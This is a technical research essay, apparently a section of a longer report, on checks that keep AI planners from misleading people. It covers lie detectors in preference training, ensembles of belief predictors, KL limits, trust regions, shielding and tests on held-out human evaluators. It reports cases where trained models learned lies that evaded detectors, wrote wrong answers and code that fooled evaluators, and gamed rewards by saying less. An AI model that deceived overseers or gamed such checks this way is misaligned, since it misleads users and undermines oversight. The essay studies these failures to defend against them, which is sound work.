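These two successes offer limited reassurance about a deception check. Both systems were trying to influence people, which only requires a model of people that is right often enough. If some of the adversary's tricks fail, it loses a few choices. A deception check has to be right about the one plan that the planner picks. If anything, the results suggest that learning to influence people from a model of them is easier than using such a model to prevent such influence. Neither study tested people at different levels of optimization, so the results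 can't show whether the influence would have kept growing.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the accuracy of a learned check, the training method and the KL penalty, so their study provides the most evidence on when training against such a check produces honesty. The check uses a language model's internal activations as it processes a response to estimate whether the response is deceptive. It has no model of the listener, so it does not predict what a person will believe.

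The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has shown unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts provided.

The detector was trained on 5 per cent of the examples. For the rest, a formula simulated human raters who like a convenient lie unless somebody exposes it. It assigned a value of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie, then converted these values into probabilities of preferring one answer to the other. The simulated raters preferred a missed lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time. For a detected lie, the formula gives about 12 per cent, although the paper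 reports 5 per cent.

Let q be the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. If the trained model could not tell which of its lies would be caught, a lie would be worth 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q on average. This exceeds the truth's value of 1 only when q is below one-third, so a detector that caught half of all lies would make honesty the better policy.

The outcome was very different. Models trained with group relative policy optimization became mostly deceptive whenever the detector's sensitivity was below roughly 70 per cent, and in some runs over 85 per cent of their responses were deceptive. Lying was rewarded at those levels only because the models' lies had become much harder to detect than the lies in the dataset. The sensitivity that the researchers had measured beforehand therefore no longer applied. A belief predictor would face the same Goodhart effect.

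| Training method | Detector's sensitivity in training | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Group relative policy optimization is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it generates itself. It tries several answers to each question, and training strengthens those with the highest reward, so a lie that earns a high reward becomes more common. The off-policy method, direct preference optimization, learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. The rate of deception in models trained this way rose gradually as the detector became less sensitive and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic levels of sensitivity. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the method may have been largely unable to learn which lies would pass, and mostly learned how often lies were preferred overall.

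The effect of the KL penalty depended on the detector's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of about 68 per cent, a weak penalty left around 90 per cent of responses as undetected lies, and the share of deceptive responses fell towards zero as the penalty grew stronger. At a sensitivity of about 91 per cent, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. The penalty kept the model close to a starting policy that was already fairly honest, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit when the starting policy is deceptive.

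High detector sensitivity may have worked partly because the reward model was weak. This separate model, trained on preferences derived from the labelling formula, supplied the on-policy models' rewards. A detector that catches 95 per cent of lies misses only about 3,000 of 65,000 deceptive answers, and the reward model seems to have missed the pattern with so few examples. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, they generally found more deception at the same sensitivity. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so a sensitivity that kept them honest might be too low for more capable ones.

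Two features of the experiment probably carry over to belief predictors: a check's accuracy on existing behaviour can be a poor guide to its accuracy after training, and an on-policy method gives a model more opportunity to find the check's errors. The 70 per cent figure, as the researchers expect, depends on the dataset and on the values assigned to lies and truths.

The comparison is also limited because a lie detector reads the speaker's activations, not the listener's beliefs. The house seller's remark about parking is true, so it would not count as deceptive in this dataset. If the seller doesn't know that buyers will infer a garage, its activations may look the same as when it describes the kitchen. A lie detector could also flag a falsehood that no buyer would believe. A formula labelled the answers and nobody read them as a listener would, so the experiment has no measurement of b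 and no b̂.

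## Ensembles and limits on optimization

If a planner compares 1,000 plans, a tenth of them deceptive, and its single predictor misses 2 per cent of deceptive plans, it has an 87 per cent chance of choosing a deceptive one, assuming that every missed deception outscores the honest plans. The developer could add two more predictors with the same miss rate and reject any plan flagged by at least one of the three. If their misses are independent, a deceptive plan passes all three with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and the chance that any of the 100 deceptive plans passes is about 0.1 per cent.

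Now suppose that 1 per cent of deceptive plans fool every predictor, and only the remaining misses are independent. The chance that at least one deceptive plan passes is then at least

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 per cent.

A second predictor lowers the risk from 87 to 64 per cent, and all further predictors together lower it by less than one percentage point. The risk falls to 2 per cent only if no more than one in 5,000 deceptive plans fools the whole ensemble, the same accuracy a single predictor would have needed.

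A developer can estimate how often predictors share misses by testing them on deceptive plans whose effects on people are already known. Among 1,000 such plans, three predictors with independent misses would almost never all miss the same one. If they share misses on 1 per cent of the plans, all three would miss about ten. A count near zero is encouraging, but only for the kinds of deception in the sample.

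### Ways of combining predictions

An ensemble of k predictors gives k estimates of the observer's belief, b̂₁ to b̂ₖ, and so k falsities Fᵢ = F(b̂ᵢ, s). In the planner's score, the developer can replace the single falsity with any of these:

- the average of the Fᵢ
- the worst case, which is the largest Fᵢ
- the average plus μ times the variance of the Fᵢ, so that the planner also pays for disagreement

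These rules combine falsities rather than beliefs, and averaging beliefs can hide errors. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0.2, and one predictor puts a person's estimate at 0.1 while another puts it at 0.3. The average of the two predicted estimates is exactly right, although each is off by 0.1.

The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose nine of ten predictors predict that the buyer's probability of a garage will stay at 0.20 after the remark about parking, while the tenth predicts that it will rise to 0.80. The remark has a usefulness of 0.60, λ is 1, and the plain truth scores 0.29 under every rule.

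| Rule | Combined falsity | Score of the remark | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.26 | 0.34 | Remark |
| Average plus half the variance | 0.28 | 0.32 | Remark |
| Average plus the standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.16 | Truth |
| Worst case | 0.80 | −0.20 | Truth |

The variance has little effect here because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. A developer who copies the weight μ from work on reward models, whose scores have a different scale, could get a penalty that does almost nothing.

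The worst-case rule is the safest of these but also raises the most false alarms. If each predictor independently flags 5 per cent of honest plans, the rule rejects 14 per cent of them with three predictors and 40 per cent with ten. A planner choosing among 900 honest plans loses little when 14 per cent are rejected at random, since its best remaining plan is on average only about 0.05 standard deviations less useful. Systematic false alarms do more harm. If one predictor flags every mention of the roof, for example, the seller can't tell a buyer that the roof is new.

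### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules on reward models. They followed Gao and colleagues' method, with a reward model of 7 billion parameters as the gold standard and much smaller proxies. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels, to match a rate of disagreement that is roughly common among human annotators. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

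Using an ensemble of 44-million-parameter proxies instead of a single proxy to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The gold score never declined when the ensemble used its members' lowest score or penalised disagreement between them, but it did decline with noisy labels when the ensemble used only their average score.

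Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single proxy, stopping overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse. The ensemble therefore let the developers constrain the policy less. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

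Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They combined five random seeds for pretraining on general text with five for fine-tuning on a particular task, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

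Selection exposed their differences. One reward model chose the best of several summaries, and the other models then scored its choice.

| Candidates | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a model chose a summary from 64 candidates, it scored that summary 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining did. Models that shared its pretraining reproduced about half of that excess, so they would be poor at detecting its errors.

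Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did better. In one test, the reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with the starting policy's output. The selected summary scored higher 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five that had different fine-tuning, and 90.0 per cent with five that had different pretraining. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them. Using the lowest score instead gave 88.3 per cent with different pretraining. The advantage that Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules may therefore depend on how noisy the labels are and how small the reward models are.

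Varied pretraining didn't eliminate overoptimization. With the smallest reward models for summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 for policies trained with a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for those trained with the more varied ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found behaviours that every member of an ensemble rewarded. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8 per cent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. A model trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. This last case is worrying for a deception check, since a seller could likewise learn that the easiest way to avoid a predicted falsehood is to say less.

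The researchers' explanation is that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree much more about cases near the boundary between good and bad answers than about cases far from the training data. If every member has learned to favour length, for instance, all of them will give high scores to answers much longer than any they were trained on, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect on those answers.

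### Later work on ensembles

Much of the later work reduces the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network and obtained gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other variants, such as averaging the weights of several models, and cites a comparison in which small trainable additions throughout the network worked better than separate output layers alone. Eisenstein and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the designs that need the least computation, because members that share nearly all of a network will probably share many of its errors.

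Models from different developers vary more. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one with a deliberate flaw. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs on average. For one type of flaw involving fake or unsupported authority, the rate ranged from 34 to 98 per cent, so the strong models in an ensemble could compensate for the weak ones. When the flaw was a missing caveat, the rate ranged from 21 to 77 per cent and averaged 60, so even the best model was wrong on nearly a quarter of those pairs. These rates don't show how often several models were wrong on the same pair, but they give little reason to expect an ensemble to be safe against missing caveats, which can mislead a reader without any false statement.

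Liu and colleagues also repaired individual models. They used pairs that a model had ranked incorrectly to find directions in its internal activations associated with the flaws, then removed those directions' influence on the score. The share of correct preferences rose by 21.1 percentage points on the flaws they targeted. A developer could try the same on a belief predictor, given examples where its predictions differ from what people believed.

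Combining goals in one score can also go wrong even when each part is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. When they added the two rewards, the model solved 22 per cent of problems within four attempts, because short answers were easier to produce than correct ones. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it solved 58 per cent. A seller trained on U(π) − λF(b̂, s) could similarly learn to say very little. A developer could give credit for low falsity only when the seller has answered the buyer's question, though this would again rely on b̂ to detect misleading answers.

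### Why members agree on a wrong belief

Disagreement between ensemble members trained with different random seeds mostly measures how much their predictions depend on the seed, and doesn't measure errors in their shared assumptions. If every member assumes that Ann, the umbrella carrier, would lose as much as Ben by getting wet, they all estimate that she believes the chance of rain is 0.25, which is the true chance, when she actually believes it is 0.50.

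If each ensemble member were trained on a different sample of 1,000 mornings, their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.009, but the error is 0.25, nearly 30 times as large. More data would bring the estimates closer together without reducing this error, because Ann's behaviour alone doesn't reveal her belief.

Members with different assumptions would at least disagree. If the assumed loss is 4, 6 or 8, the inferred belief is 0.50, 0.33 or 0.25, and the worst-case falsity is 0.25, which is correct for Ann. But the ensemble also assigns a falsity of 0.25 to Ben, whose loss really is 8 and who is right about the rain, so a weather app would be penalized for having told him the truth. A wider range of assumptions makes this worse, since an assumed loss of 2 implies that both of them are certain it will rain. The developer needs some direct data on beliefs to decide which assumptions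 to keep.

The most useful assumptions to vary are those that change what a person concludes from the same behaviour: how much they read, what they expected beforehand, how suspicious they are, and how deeply they reason about the planner's motives. Three examples follow, two of them from the section on behaviours that predictors misjudge.

| Behaviour | Assumption about the observer | Predicted falsity |
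|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't mention a leaking roof | Expects sellers to disclose leaks | 0.80 |
| | Draws no conclusion from silence | 0.50 |
| | Expects owners of sound roofs to boast | 0.20 |
| Robot carries one plate and waits | Trusts the robot's behaviour | 0.23 |
| | Considers that the robot may be influencing them | 0.02 |
| Seller discloses the leak on page 38 of 40 | Stops reading after ten pages | 0.50 |
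| | Reads everything | 0.00 |

Different seeds would spread the predictions slightly around each of these values, but the values themselves depend on the assumptions. They also depend on the buyer's starting beliefs. If the buyer who stops reading had initially put the probability of a leak at 0.1, the falsity would be 0.90 instead of 0.50.

No single assumption about buyers is cautious in every case. Trusting buyers draw the wrong conclusion from silence, but they believe a true statement more readily than suspicious buyers do. If a house has a garage and the seller says so, the falsity is 0.17 for a trusting buyer and 0.63 for a distrustful one. The worst-case rule penalizes the seller by the higher figure, even though the statement is true. If a survey shows that only a tenth of buyers are that distrustful, weighting the ensemble members by those proportions gives a falsity of about 0.22,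 but it risks neglecting a small group whom some plan badly misleads.

Varied assumptions also leave gaps. The ensemble will catch the remark about parking only if at least one member connects it with a garage.

### Limits on search

A developer can also leave the predictor unchanged and restrict how far the planner optimizes against it. The simplest way is to cap the number of plans it compares. In reinforcement learning, the usual tools are early stopping and a KL penalty.

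Early stopping requires some sign that the score no longer tracks the goal, and disagreement within an ensemble is one candidate. When Coste and colleagues optimized the average score with noisy labels, the variance between members grew to roughly two and a half times its starting value. When they penalized disagreement, it rose by about 20 per cent. But an error that all members share doesn't produce disagreement, so training could continue well after it starts to do harm.

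A KL penalty may also fail if the predictor occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential. They modify a policy so that it behaves almost exactly as before but, with a small probability c/t, produces an output that scores above t. As t grows, these outputs become rarer but score higher, so they still add at least about c to the average score.

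The KL divergence of this policy is roughly

(c/t) × [log(c / (t × P)) − 1],

where P is the starting policy's probability of a score above t. If P is 1/t³ and c is 10, the rare outputs add about 15 to the average score. The KL divergence is about 0.15 when t is 1,000 and about 0.0003 when t is a million. The planner can therefore gain as much as it likes at almost no cost in KL divergence, while the true value of its behaviour stays about where it began. With an exponential tail, P is e^(−t), and the same construction has a KL divergence of about 10 for a gain of about 10.

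The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce other policies. The scores they examined from two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text strings with very high rewards. Producing the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13.

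A deception check has some protection against this failure. For yes-or-no facts, falsity has a maximum, so the error from underestimating it, λ[F(b, s) − F(b̂, s)], has one too. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Here that would also require U(π) to be bounded, as it is when it measures the chance of a visit.

Bounded errors can still do harm. The paper proves that weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. That independence is doubtful for a deception check, because misleading plans probably have the largest errors. In one of the paper's counterexamples, only plans of middling true value have errors. Very high scores then come mostly from those plans, so beyond some point, selecting for higher scores no longer finds better plans.

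A hard limit on KL divergence does provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the predictor. Let q be the share of missed deceptions among the starting policy's plans and p their share after training. If the KL divergence is at most K, then

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K.

In the example with 1,000 plans, q is 0.2 per cent because a tenth of plans are deceptive and the predictor misses 2 per cent of those. The table shows the largest p that each limit allows. The last column shows how much each limit restricts the gain in average score. It assumes that scores under the starting policy are normally distributed, so the average can rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

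| Limit K | Largest possible share of missed deceptions | Largest possible rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 0.45 standard deviations |
| 1 | 25% | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 6.2 | 100% | 3.5 standard deviations |

A limit tight enough to guarantee that deception is rare thus leaves little room for any improvement. These are worst cases, because a planner need not use its whole allowance on deception. The guarantee also depends on q. A seller that already makes the remark about parking in half its conversations can keep making it that often with a KL divergence of zero.

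### A trust region for an observer model

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), an early robotics study, measured what happens to people's judgments when a planner optimizes too far against a model of their beliefs. The planner controlled a robot arm and aimed to show which of two objects the arm was reaching for. It maximized the probability that an observer would give to the correct object, with more weight on the early part of the movement. In the notation used here, it minimized F(b̂, s), where s is the robot's real goal.

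The model assumes that people expect efficient movement. For each possible goal G, it computes how much longer or rougher the robot's whole path would be than the best direct path to G if the robot finished as efficiently as it could. If this excess is x(G), the observer's belief in G is proportional to the prior belief multiplied by e^(−x(G)).

Suppose an undecided observer sees a robot make a movement whose extra cost is 2 if it is reaching for the object on the right and 4 if it is reaching for the one on the left. The model gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.88. If the robot swings out much further, so that the costs are 20 and 24, the probability rises to 0.98. A real person would more likely wonder what the robot was doing, because the movement makes no sense for either object. The model can't produce that reaction because the two goals are its only hypotheses.

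In the two-object case, Dragan and Srinivasa showed that their model always favours an even wider swing. So they added a trust region, a limit on the cost of the movement, within which they expected the model to be accurate. They tested limits from 10 to 320, along with the most predictable movement, which went straight to its goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched one slow video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The average score rose until the limit reached 40. It didn't decline significantly after that, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. At the highest limits, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, so the score contained little information about the middle of the movement.

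In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the movement, guessed the robot's goal, and rated their confidence. Confidence, counted against them when they guessed wrong, was higher at a limit of 40 than for the direct movement or at a limit of 320 (p = 0.03 for the overall difference). The belief that the robot was heading for neither object also increased as the swing grew wider. Predicted belief kept improving with wider swings, while people's understanding peaked and then got worse.

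This is overoptimization of an observer model, measured on people. It differs from a test of a deception check because the researchers assumed the model instead of learning it from data, and their robot had no reason to mislead anyone. The decline also appeared only in the follow-up, which compared just three movements.

The trust region had little downside in this experiment, because swings beyond 40 didn't help people. A much tighter limit would have lost some of the benefit, since every movement with a limit of 20 or more was significantly easier to read than the direct one. Finding the right limit required tests on people, and the right limit may differ between tasks and observers.

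A trust region limits how much behaviour surprises the observer, whereas a KL penalty limits how far it moves from a starting policy. For a house seller, a trust region could exclude a forty-page disclosure or a strange phrase, but it would probably allow the remark about parking, which sounds normal.

### Removing the incentive to mislead

A developer can also change the planner's training so that it gains nothing from a false belief, or discard policies that deceive. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares one method of each kind in two small games.

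In the war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender holds its position or retreats, and the opponent sees only this choice before deciding whether to attack. The defender earns 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for holding when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. In practice the opponent attacks only when the defender retreats, so the defender does best by always holding, which is a bluff when it is weak.

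| Defender's policy | Defender's average reward | Opponent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Hold only when strong | 2.8 | 1.0 |

A path-specific objective removes chosen routes by which an action can affect the agent's reward. The developer draws a graph of what influences what in the game and deletes the arrow from the defender's choice to the opponent's decision. During training, the opponent's decision then no longer depends on what the defender does. The defender can't gain by looking strong, so it learns to retreat when weak. In the real game, this honest policy lowers its average reward by 0.1.

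The loss in performance is much larger in the second game. One player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report, and the other bets on what the number is. The reporter is rewarded when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can get a larger reward if the other player bets on the next number. An agent without safeguards learns to lie on those occasions, so the other player's bet is right 90 per cent of the time. A path-specific objective removes the reporter's only route to reward, so every report is equally good in training and the agent learns nothing. The other player can then do no better than a one-in-three guess.

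Shielding keeps the reporter's influence and tests for deception instead. Sahbane and colleagues implemented it as follows:

1. Start with a reference policy that the developer knows to be honest.
2. Search for a policy that earns more.
3. Go through every possible setting of the game. Reject the new policy if, in any setting, the other player holds a false belief that the agent doesn't share, and the agent intended to cause that player's decision.
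4. If the new policy passes, make it the reference and continue.

The test infers belief from behaviour. In the war game, the opponent is taken to believe that the defender is strong if the opponent acts as it would on seeing a strong defender and would act differently on seeing a weak one. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, including the one where the agent had learned nothing from the path-specific objective.

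Both methods need a correct causal graph of the game. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from and the other player's exact policy, and it has to test every setting. The war game has two settings and the betting game has six, but a house with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million, even without counting what a buyer might say.

For the house seller, a path-specific objective would train on a visit rate that doesn't depend on the seller's remarks. This removes the pressure to find hints that the belief predictor misses, and doesn't require a belief predictor. But it also removes the reward for describing the house well. A developer could try to remove only the effect that remarks have through buyers' beliefs about the house, and keep other effects, such as that of offering a convenient time. That requires estimating how many buyers would have come had their beliefs stayed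 the same, and if the estimate is wrong, some of the incentive to influence those beliefs returns. The method also doesn't correct a seller that already makes misleading remarks, because it only stops training from rewarding them.

If a developer replaced the exact test in shielding with a learned belief predictor, a long search could again find a deceptive policy that the predictor misses. The shield would then use that policy as the reference when testing later policies for intent, so one missed deception could make others harder to detect.

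## Testing the planner's behaviour on people held out from training

A developer who relies on ensembles or limits on search still doesn't know what real people believe after they meet the plan that the planner picked. A held-out human check measures this directly. The people who take part have had no role in training the planner or the predictor, and the developer compares their beliefs with facts that someone has verified separately. For the house seller, a sound check could go as follows:

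1. Freeze the seller, including its instructions, its belief predictor, λ and the number of plans it compares.
2. Before collecting any results, write down which facts to ask about and how large an error counts as deception. Include facts that the seller would rather not mention.
3. Recruit new people who resemble the eventual buyers, and assign them at random either to talk to the seller or to read a plain list of facts about the same house.
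4. Afterwards, ask everyone how likely each fact is, if possible with a scoring rule that rewards honest reports.
5. Compute F(b, s) for each person and compare it with F(b̂, s) for the same conversation.
6. Do the same for copies of the seller at several levels of optimization, and mix the copies in random order.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so the developer doesn't have to ask buyers for their initial beliefs. Asking about garages beforehand might make them wary.

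### Why testing the predictor beforehand is not enough

Developers usually test a predictor before a planner optimizes against it. A predictor that fails isn't worth using, but developers learn little from a good result about the plans the planner will choose. If one ordinary plan in ten is deceptive and the predictor misses 2 per cent of the deceptive ones, only two ordinary plans in 1,000 are missed deceptions. A developer who tries 300 ordinary plans on people therefore has a 55 per cent chance of including none of these.

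If missed deceptions always outscore honest plans, a planner that compares 1,000 plans picks a missed deception 87 per cent of the time, so ten conversations would contain about nine of them. If missed deceptions are only one standard deviation more useful than honest plans, the planner picks one 3.5 per cent of the time, and 300 conversations would contain about ten.

For the same reason, a result at one level of optimization doesn't carry over to a higher one, so a developer who lets the planner compare more plans needs a new check.

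### How many people a check needs

If each person has the same chance r of being deceived, the chance that n independent checks find nobody deceived is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 300, this drops to 5 per cent when r is about 1 per cent. Finding nobody deceived among 300 people therefore rules out rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3/n if nobody is found deceived, and reaching the same limit takes more people if someone is.

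| Limit on the rate | People needed if none is deceived | If one is deceived | If two are deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 deceived buyers in a million conversations, so testing a widely used planner may require the lower rows of the table.

These numbers assume independent checks. Suppose 30 buyers talk to the seller about each of ten houses, and the house alone determines whether the seller misleads people. The 300 conversations then amount to ten checks, and a clean result only rules out rates above 26 per cent. A better test uses 300 different houses with one buyer each.

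They also assume that people hardly ever get a fact wrong for other reasons. If 2 per cent of buyers misread even the plain list of facts, 300 conversations with an honest seller will produce about six false beliefs. The developer then has to compare the two groups. Each group needs about 3,800 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

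### What people approve of and what they believe

People are easy to mislead, which is a good reason not to train on their judgments of whether the planner's answers are right. This doesn't necessarily rule out using people as a standard in other ways.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, with rewards that imitated human approval. The question-answering model's reward came from a model of how people judge either answers to such questions or chatbot replies in general. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

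The researchers then had people judge answers produced before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Readers without a time limit provided the correct answers about the passages, and a much larger set of tests determined whether the programs were correct.

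| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of such answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program. The evaluator could see the mistake in the original program, but the new one was harder to read and passed every test the evaluator wrote.

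The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval, people accepted far fewer of the wrong answers.

A developer who looked only at approval would have seen an improvement of 6 to 14 points. The researchers found the harm by comparing the same people's judgments with answers they knew to be correct. A house buyer might likewise rate the seller as helpful and honest after the remark about parking, and then put the probability of a garage at 0.80. The rating would count in the seller's favour even though the 0.80 shows that the buyer has a false belief. A held-out check measures people's mistakes, so people only have to be a reliable source for b, and s has to come from elsewhere.

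Measuring b also takes care. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were, but warn against reading the replies as probabilities because they deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers. The students' pay also encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100 per cent confidence and $4 at 75 per cent, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. A student who was 55 per cent sure could therefore expect $5.40 from claiming certainty but only $3.10 from claiming 75 per cent confidence.

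The researchers hired 45 evaluators for the passages and kept 35, after removing people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. This filter makes sense in a study of competent evaluators, but in a deception check it would remove the people whom the planner is most likely to deceive. A developer can instead screen for attention with questions unrelated to the planner's behaviour.

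### Text made checkable for a small model

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) optimized a language model against a much smaller one and then tested people on the results. The small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" role. In each new round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier provers.

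In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They first had trouble with a prover trained only to reach correct answers, whose solutions became long and later almost unintelligible. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as they had judged solutions from before training, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness.

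This is one of the few studies that optimize against a learned model and test people at several stages. Encouragingly, solutions that were easier for the small model to check were also easier for people to check. The results for the sneaky prover are less encouraging. Contractors became worse at spotting the flaws in its solutions over the rounds, which suggests that a search for solutions that fool a small model also finds some that fool people.

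The evidence on the sneaky role comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy. A check at several levels of optimization would have the same problem if everyone saw the least optimized planner first, so people should see the copies in mixed order.

The verifier estimates whether a solution is correct, not whether a person will think it is, so the study doesn't measure the distance between b̂ and b. The contractors' accuracy figures cover only problems for which the researchers had both correct and incorrect solutions, which excludes about a third of the problems in each round.

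### Choosing which conversations to test

When recruiting people is expensive, a developer may prefer to test conversations where several belief predictors disagree, since at least one predictor must be wrong. This finds more failures per person, but the raw failure rate will overstate how often the planner deceives people across all conversations.

Suppose the frozen seller would produce 10,000 conversations, and the predictors disagree on 500 of them. The developer tests 200 of these 500 and 100 of the other 9,500, with one buyer each. Forty buyers in the first group and one in the second come away deceived. The raw rate is 41 in 300, or about 14 per cent. To correct it, the developer counts each tested conversation as many times as the number of conversations it represents, which is 500/200 = 2.5 in the first group and 9,500/100 = 95 in the second. The estimate is then

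(40 × 2.5 + 1 × 95) / 10,000 = 1.95 per cent.

One buyer accounts for nearly half of this estimate. With one failure in 100, the true rate among conversations where the predictors agree could be as high as 4.7 per cent, which would put the overall rate at about 5 per cent. If that buyer had not been deceived, the rate in this group could still be as high as 3 per cent.

Testing conversations where the predictors disagree is a good way to find cases for retraining, but errors that all the predictors share never prompt such a test. Putting an upper limit on the overall error rate therefore requires testing enough of the remaining conversations, chosen at random.

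Wen and colleagues had to make a similar correction. They chose 100 questions that both models answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then weighted the responses to estimate approval and accuracy over all questions.

### How a check wears out

Suppose a developer trains 20 sellers, each of which deceives 1 per cent of buyers, tests each on 300 people and releases one with no failures. Any given seller has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has one is

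1 − (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)²⁰ = 63 per cent.

The clean result no longer supports the claim that the released seller deceives fewer than 1 per cent of buyers, because the developer chose that seller because of it. To keep the chance of such a mistake at 5 per cent across all 20 sellers, the developer would need to test each one on about 600 people. Choosing a seller first and then testing only that one on 300 new people requires fewer people.

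The same thing happens more gradually if the developer reads the failed conversations and adjusts the seller until the failures stop. The seller is then partly optimized for the people in the check, even if no algorithm trained on their answers.

It is reasonable to train the predictor on the failures, since the goal is a low F(b, s) and the predictor lacked data from conversations in which the seller fooled both it and the buyer. But the retrained predictor will do best on the hints in its training data, and the seller can switch to others. Testing on the old failures can't show how well the predictor does on those other hints.

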